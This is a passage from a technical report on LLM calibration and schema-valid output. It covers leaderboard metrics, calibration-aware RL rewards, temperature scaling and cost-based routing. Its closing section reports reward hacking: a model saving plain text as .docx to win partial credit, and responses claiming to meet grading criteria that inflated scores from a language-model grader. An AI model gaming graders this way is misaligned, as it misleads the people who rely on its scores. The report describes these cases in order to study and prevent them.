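Calibration error fits badly into a leaderboard average. Suppose a leaderboard averages accuracy with 1 − ECE. One model is 70% accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, so its ECE is 0 and its combined score is 0.85. Another is 75% accurate, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well but is somewhat too high, so its ECE is 0.12 and its combined score is 0.815. The leaderboard would rank the less accurate model first, even though that model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

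News reports can also distort a reliability figure by reducing it to one number. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that this Google model has a 4.2% hallucination rate on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That rate covers only the questions the model did not answer fully correctly, which are at most 55% of the total, so its wrong answers make up at most about 2.3% of all questions. The headline makes the model look less reliable than it is and omits how often it declined to answer.

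A less flattering explanation is that developers want high accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues documented this incentive when they tested a consistency check that cut errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy. They also point out that accuracy is often the headline figure for SimpleQA, contrary to its creators' intentions, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

Developers might also avoid calibration curves because training on human feedback tends to damage calibration while making the model more useful, and curves from before and after this training would show the damage. No developer gives this reason in the documents discussed here, and there is some evidence against it, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unfavourable results about reliability. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had a slightly lower net score than its predecessor. OpenAI's researchers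 reported, in the paper that introduced SimpleQA, that all the models they tested for calibration overstated their confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission to "convention, not difficulty". Their best example is machine translation, where researchers have long built systems that estimate a translation's quality without a reference translation. Such an estimate could serve as a confidence figure, but papers rarely report it beside BLEU, the usual score, which compares a translation with a human one. The HLE case also fits this explanation, since the missing figure would have taken little work.

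Habit explains why an omission continues better than it explains why it began. OpenAI had already published calibration curves for GPT-4, and HELM had made calibration one of its main metrics, so someone must have decided to leave it out of later reports and leaderboards, or at least not asked for it. The shift to chat models, whose token probabilities are less reliable and often hidden, may have prompted the change, and habit may then have sustained it. The timing fits this explanation, but no statement from OpenAI or CRFM cited here confirms it.

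### Why schema tests are rare

The one clearly documented reason for leaving out format tests is saturation, which occurs when a test no longer distinguishes the leading models well enough. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its index for this reason, and CRFM considers saturation when it chooses tests for HELM Capabilities.

A schema test could easily fail the same requirement. On the Structured Output Benchmark, GPT-5.4's output was almost always valid, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Every model in ExtractBench scored 0 on the financial schema, so that test can't rank them either. Leaderboards would need to use schemas of intermediate difficulty or score the values as well as the structure.

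Saturation is a sensible reason to drop a test from a ranking, but a weaker reason to stop reporting its results. For a company that processes a million records a month, a failure rate of 0.7% means 7,000 broken records, while 0.1% means 1,000. That 0.6-point difference would hardly affect an average of several benchmarks.

Some evaluators may also believe that constrained decoding has solved the problem of format adherence. Providers advertise output that follows a developer's schema, so testing unaided models could seem pointless. This explanation is also an inference, and the belief would be only partly right. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding engines reject many large schemas or enforce only some of their rules. Results also depend on the combination of model, engine and schema, while most leaderboards compare only models. A fair entry would have to name the engine,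 and the same open model could appear several times with different scores.

### Proposals for reporting calibration

Hu and colleagues answer the objection that new reporting is unnecessary because calibration will improve by itself as models become more capable. They cite a study of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in which errors accumulated during generation at about the same rate regardless of size. That study concerns the quality of long generated text more than the match between confidence and correctness, so it is weak evidence on this point. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.1 on ConfidenceBench but not on the Polymarket questions, so calibration still has to be measured.

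Another objection is that users often prefer confident, direct answers. Hu and colleagues reply that a company can measure confidence without showing it to users. When confidence is low, the software could run a search or send the question to a person, and still present a single answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that major leaderboards add a column for it. They also want paper reviewers to treat a missing calibration score like missing information about training settings. Adding the score is the smallest of the proposed changes because it leaves existing scores as they are.

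The main difficulty is deciding what to report in a calibration column. Stated confidence depends on how the model is asked for it, and there is no standard prompt, so figures would not be comparable if each developer chose its own prompt and method. Reporting only ECE would favour models that state the same confidence for every answer, and a Brier score would need to appear beside the score that constant confidence would get. Even when a leaderboard has a calibration column, an entry can be left blank, as it is for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the HLE leaderboard.

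Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra measures will change much while the main scores still reward guessing. They propose versions of existing benchmarks whose prompts state the penalty for an error. On SWE-bench, for instance, a wrong software patch now scores the same as an admission that the model couldn't fix the problem. With a penalty, the wrong patch would score lower.

This change would affect developers' incentives most directly, but it would break the comparison with older results. Even an instruction that carries no penalty can change a score considerably, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Leaderboard maintainers would have to rerun older models, some of which are no longer available. Someone would also have to choose the penalty, and a multiple-choice test such as GPQA would need a way to abstain. The new scores would still not show whether answers given with a stated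 confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, so a benchmark might also need a calibration column. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible.

**A separate calibration suite.** Hu and colleagues also support calibration scores beside accuracy, but in addition they propose a suite that tests four properties:

- whether confidence matches correctness;
- whether a model can follow a stated probability, for example by choosing each number from 1 to 10 equally often when asked for a random one;
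- whether its answers are as varied as people's when many answers are valid;
- whether it makes good decisions about when to use a tool, ask for help or abstain.

A dedicated suite could use its own questions and prompts without changing older benchmarks. But the four properties may not belong together. A model that always picks 7 as its random number could still reliably distinguish its right factual answers from its wrong ones, and an average of the four results would hide this. Measuring variety also requires deciding how varied the answers should be, which is partly a matter of judgement. Hu and colleagues accept that the properties may need different remedies, but argue that shortcomings in all four reflect a model's failure to represent its own uncertainty accurately. They don't claim that this failure is the only cause, and they present no experiment showing that improving one property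 improves the others.

Kalai and colleagues make the more practical objection that separate benchmarks for hallucination rarely reach the main leaderboards and so have little influence. AA-Omniscience is a partial counterexample. It began in 2025 as a dedicated test of knowledge and restraint, and journalists now report its results for new Google models. Its index gives developers a reason to reduce wrong answers, even though most other benchmarks still score errors and abstentions the same. However, it does not collect confidence figures from models.

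None of these proposals covers output format, which is partly easier to fix. CRFM publishes every request and response behind its HELM leaderboards, so anyone can count the replies that its scoring software could not parse. Confidence is harder to recover afterwards. If the original run didn't include a prompt for confidence or save the token probabilities, someone has to run the benchmark again.

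## How the results inform training, model choice and deployment

Training can damage calibration as well as repair it. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). After pre-training, which taught GPT-4 only to predict text, the probabilities it gave to the option letters on part of MMLU closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after post-training, which taught it to follow instructions and used human feedback.

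*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B to narrow down the cause of poor calibration. The original and a version trained further on example responses were better calibrated than a version that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. Predicting text and imitating examples both use log loss, a proper scoring rule, so they reward accurate probabilities, while preference optimization does not. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that a different training objective could preserve calibration.

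### Rewards that score confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual reward counts only correctness, so it encourages guessing just as plain accuracy does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier term. The model states a confidence c with its answer and earns

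reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero only when c = p, so the average reward is highest when the model reports its actual chance of being right. That maximum, p², rises with p, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the message sorter has a 60% chance of being right with "billing". Its average reward is 0.36 if it reports 0.6, but 0.20 if it reports 1.

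Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the necessary ones. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
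| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model to rate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA and greatly improved calibration there. On the other datasets, it halved the calibration error compared with training on the correctness-only reward, but its ECE of 0.21 is still high. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward in a different algebraic form and got a similar result. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

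The balance between the two terms matters because, with the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B this way in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on every dataset. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR causes a milder version of the problem. An answer with probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, then earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, while "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some sources removed.

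| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier term (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

A company might want a model to decline questions it will probably get wrong, so part of this drop could be acceptable. But on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the last two rewards cut accuracy from 39–53% to almost zero, including on problems the model could have solved. A flawed reward doesn't always do visible harm, since doubling the Brier term had hardly any effect on an easier mathematics set.

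Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalty threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. They prove that averaging the penalty rule over many thresholds gives a reward that a model can never increase by deliberately answering wrong. RLCR is one such average, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on threshold t. Training with RLCR in effect trains a model for tests with many different penalties, most of them low.

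### Getting a model to try low confidence

Before reinforcement learning, the three open models tested in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, so there were few low-confidence responses to reward. To address this, the paper uses CalibSFT, which adds a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning.

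The developer samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence. The target is halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 60% of attempts, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one, and the average target is still 0.6. The training data contain equally many responses for each target value, so low targets are no longer rare. From wrong responses, the model learns only the confidence figure, not the reasoning.

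On six question sets, Gemma4-E2B had an average ECE of 0.234 after RLCR alone and 0.125 after CalibSFT followed by RLCR. Its AUROC rose less, from 0.705 to 0.740. On Qwen3-8B, adding CalibSFT cut the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics, the training subject, and from 0.312 to 0.182 in other subjects. The supervised training in CalibSFT took 8.8 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR. Collecting the 50 responses per question took another 147 GPU-hours, though a developer can reuse them. A version with ten responses per question took about 32.

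### What trained confidence tracks

All these methods calibrate models better on questions similar to the training questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, their probability of choosing the right option. They then compared the predictions with the models' accuracy and with their consistency, meaning how strongly each model favoured a single option, right or wrong.

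On arithmetic questions similar to the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics differed from the training topics, the correlation was higher with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Consistency is useful because a good model is usually right when it strongly favours one option. But it can't be used to detect a wrong answer that the model always gives, and on many such questions the trained confidence was far too high.

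Yax and colleagues used small models that answered without reasoning, and they read confidence from the models' activations rather than from text, so their result doesn't prove that RLCR or CalibSFT works the same way. It is consistent with both methods' weaker calibration on unfamiliar questions. For the message sorter, the result is a reason to repeat the calibration test whenever the company launches a product customers have not written about before.

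### Rewards for valid output

Schema validity is easier to reward than calibration, because a program can check each output without being given the right answer. But when nearly every output fails, a model learns little from an all-or-nothing reward. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* by giving partial credit for the share of an output's tokens that were correct, even if a missing bracket made the whole output unreadable. On new schemas from the same collection, Llama 3.1 8B's share of valid outputs rose from 36% to 80%, compared with 61% after supervised training on examples. However, its score on school mathematics problems answered in JSON fell from 95.9% to 90.9%.

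A reward for validity alone would give full marks to a valid record with the wrong category, so developers combine it with a reward for the contents. The combinations imply different priorities:

- *SO-Bench* (2025) multiplies the share of correct fields by 0.8 if the output is readable but breaks the schema. A record that breaks the schema with all four fields right earns 0.80, more than a valid record with three right, which earns 0.75.
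- *ReportLogic* (2026) checks the contents only if the format is valid, to stop the model from learning the right labels while forgetting the schema.
- *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) multiplies a score for form by a score for content, and gives 0 to anything a program can't decode.

The SO-Bench rule would suit a company that can repair records automatically, but one whose software rejects every invalid record should give those records no credit. Dropping the validity reward altogether is risky, since *RL-Struct* (2025) reports a sharp fall in readable JSON when this reward was removed.

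### Correcting confidence after training

A company that can't retrain its model can still correct the confidence figures. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended temperature scaling in their 2017 study of image classifiers. It uses the same formula as the temperature setting for sampling, but applies it to the finished confidence figure. For a single figure c,

new c = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T)).

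A T above 1 moves confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. The company chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on a small set of messages with known categories, then tests it on different messages. Fitting T takes far less data than retraining the model, because T is a single number.

The overconfident sorter from the start of the report gives half its answers a confidence of 0.99 and gets 90% of them right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.8 and gets 50% right. The best temperature T is about 2.5, which changes 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.8 to 0.64 and lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.09. Some error remains because a single temperature can't correct both groups exactly.

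Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the order can change slightly when software rescales a whole list of category probabilities. Suppose one message has 0.60 for its top category and 0.10 for each of four others, and another has 0.55 and 0.45 for two categories. At T = 2.5, the top figures become 0.34 and 0.52, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling also can't help a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, because it would only replace one constant with another.

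*DiCal* (2026) proposes another correction that leaves the model unchanged, and warns that better calibration can make users trust answers that are still wrong.

### Choosing a model by cost

Suppose each wrongly sorted message costs the company $4 in delays and extra work. People sort the messages that a model marks "unknown", and a person can sort a message correctly for $1. The company tests two models on 1,000 messages.

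| | Correct | Wrong | "unknown" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 880 | 110 | 10 | $450 |
| Model Y | 820 | 40 | 140 | $300 |

Model X is more accurate, but Model Y is cheaper when an error costs more than about 1.9 times as much as sorting a message by hand. Model Y makes 70 fewer errors but passes 130 more messages to people, and 130/70 is about 1.9.

Format errors can also change which model to choose. If a model costs $2 per 1,000 messages but breaks the format in 40% of its replies, the software needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 attempts per message, which raises the cost to $3.33. A model that costs $3 and never breaks the format is cheaper. This calculation assumes that each attempt fails independently. If 2% of the messages fail every time, people have to sort those 20 messages, which costs $20, far more than all the model calls.

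### When to ask a person

The same two costs give a rule for using confidence. If the sorter is right with probability c, accepting its answer costs an average of (1 − c) × E, where E is the cost of an error. Review costs R. Software should therefore accept the answer when

(1 − c) × E < R, which means c > 1 − R/E.

With E = $4 and R = $1, the threshold is 0.75. The table shows this threshold applied to sorters that each get 700 of 1,000 messages right.

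| Confidence figures | Messages reviewed | Errors left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every message | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 and 0.5, calibrated | 500 | 50 | $700 |
| 0.99 and 0.8, overconfident | 0 | 300 | $1,200 |
| 0.86 and 0.64, after temperature scaling | 500 | 50 | $700 |

The overconfident sorter costs more than having people do all the work. Temperature scaling removes the whole loss because it moves the sorter's confidence scores to the correct sides of the threshold, even though they are still not exact. A sorter that is right 80% of the time but always reports 0.8 would cost $800, so the company should prefer the less accurate sorter with two useful levels of confidence.

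A stronger model can replace the human reviewer, but it makes errors too. If it is wrong on a share e of the messages it receives, the threshold becomes 1 − R/E − e. Suppose it costs one cent per message and gets 80% of the uncertain messages right. Sending it the 500 messages marked 0.5 would cost $5 and leave 100 errors. At $4 per error, and including the 50 errors in the other half, the total would be $605. This is cheaper than human review but leaves three times as many errors, so the choice depends heavily on whether $4 is a fair estimate of the cost of an error. For a report of a stolen account, where an error might cost $40, the threshold for human review would be 0.975.

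The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and in *Typedbench* a similar rule more than doubled Jev's costs because Jev was underconfident. The rule's decisions also depend on how the prompt asks for confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate their confidence in the same fixed answers, using prompts that were worded differently but equivalent in meaning. With a threshold of 0.8, changing the prompt reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer. They used only 100 trivia questions. A company can avoid the problem by setting its threshold with the exact prompt it will use.

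### A measured case of routing

The CalibSFT researchers tested routing on 4,828 mathematics questions. Qwen3-8B answered each question and stated its confidence, and if that confidence was below a threshold, software passed the question to Qwen3.7-Flash, a stronger model. The researchers used half the questions to choose a threshold that should, with 95% certainty, keep accuracy within 2 percentage points of what they would get by sending every question to the stronger model.

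| | Questions passed on | Stronger model's tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the stronger model | 100% | 0% | 82.6% |
| RLCR | 45.9% | 23.3% | 83.3% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 39.2% | 36.1% | 82.5% |

With CalibSFT, the small model kept 61% of the questions but saved only 36% of the stronger model's tokens, probably because the questions it passed on needed longer solutions. A cost estimate based only on the number of questions would have overstated the savings.

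These questions came from the subject the small model was trained on. In a related test, the same researchers let models answer only when the error rate was guaranteed to be at most 20%. Outside mathematics, models trained with five methods without CalibSFT could not meet this condition at any threshold, so they answered no questions. With CalibSFT, they answered 17% to 23% of the questions, while a perfect ranking of the same kind of answers would have let them answer 54.5%.

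Uncertainty can also trigger a search. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A small classifier then decided whether to look the fact up. This sent 88% of the wrong answers to the search system, compared with 15% before training.

### Prompting, constraints and retries

To get the required format, a company can rely on the prompt, retry failed requests, or use constrained decoding. Retries work well if failures are rare and random. At a failure rate of 0.7%, only 49 records in a million would fail twice in a row if the attempts were independent. Retrying format failures does not correct records that have valid JSON but the wrong category.

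Constrained decoding is the natural choice for the sorter's small schema, provided that the schema includes "unknown" and the model can reason first if it needs to. Constrained decoding can make answers worse, so the company should compare how accurate the values are with and without it on its own messages. Many engines reject schemas with hundreds of fields, so for those the company may have to rely on prompting and retries. In either case, its software should check every record.

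One host planned to move from retries to constraints. Customers of Groq, a company that runs other developers' models, reported broken tool calls from Kimi K2, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Groq replied in the community forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls* that its software would now detect more of the failed calls and return an error so that customers' programs could try again, and that constrained decoding would follow later.

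Moonshot publishes a test for such problems. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes one version, which sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used on its own service and compares the tool calls. It measures whether the hosted model calls a tool in the same situations and whether the calls fit the schema. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025.

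| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 |

All three services had a schema accuracy of 100%, but the model made 13% fewer calls on Fireworks than on Moonshot's main service. Measuring only schema accuracy would have missed this difference. The difference doesn't show that the missing calls were needed, because the reference is Moonshot's own service and Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests.

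Developers also use the test to find faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used it to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says Moonshot works with vLLM and similar projects on the causes of errors, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release. The practical lesson for the message sorter is to test the service the company will buy, because a benchmark result for an open model may come from a different host.

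### When the measure becomes the target

A measure can lose its value once developers train models to do well on it. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), a model had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents, and a language model scored their text. The model could earn partial credit by saving plain text with a ".docx" extension, even though Word could not open the file, and it did this increasingly often during training. The researchers stopped this by checking each file's format before scoring its contents and giving malformed files a 0.

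*OPD Before RL* (2026) found a larger effect on science questions that a language model graded against a list of criteria. After 600 training steps, 75% of one model's responses contained phrases typical of claims to have met the criteria. When the same grader rescored the responses with an instruction to ignore such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The problem was not inevitable, since the score of a model with different earlier training fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

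Both cases concern private rewards during training, and there is less evidence about published measures. The closest example is IFEval, where Pyatkin and colleagues found signs that models had learned the benchmark's particular instructions instead of the general skill. A developer could also artificially lower a published ECE by training a model to state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but no source cited here documents a case. Developers have had little reason to try, since hardly any publish a calibration figure.
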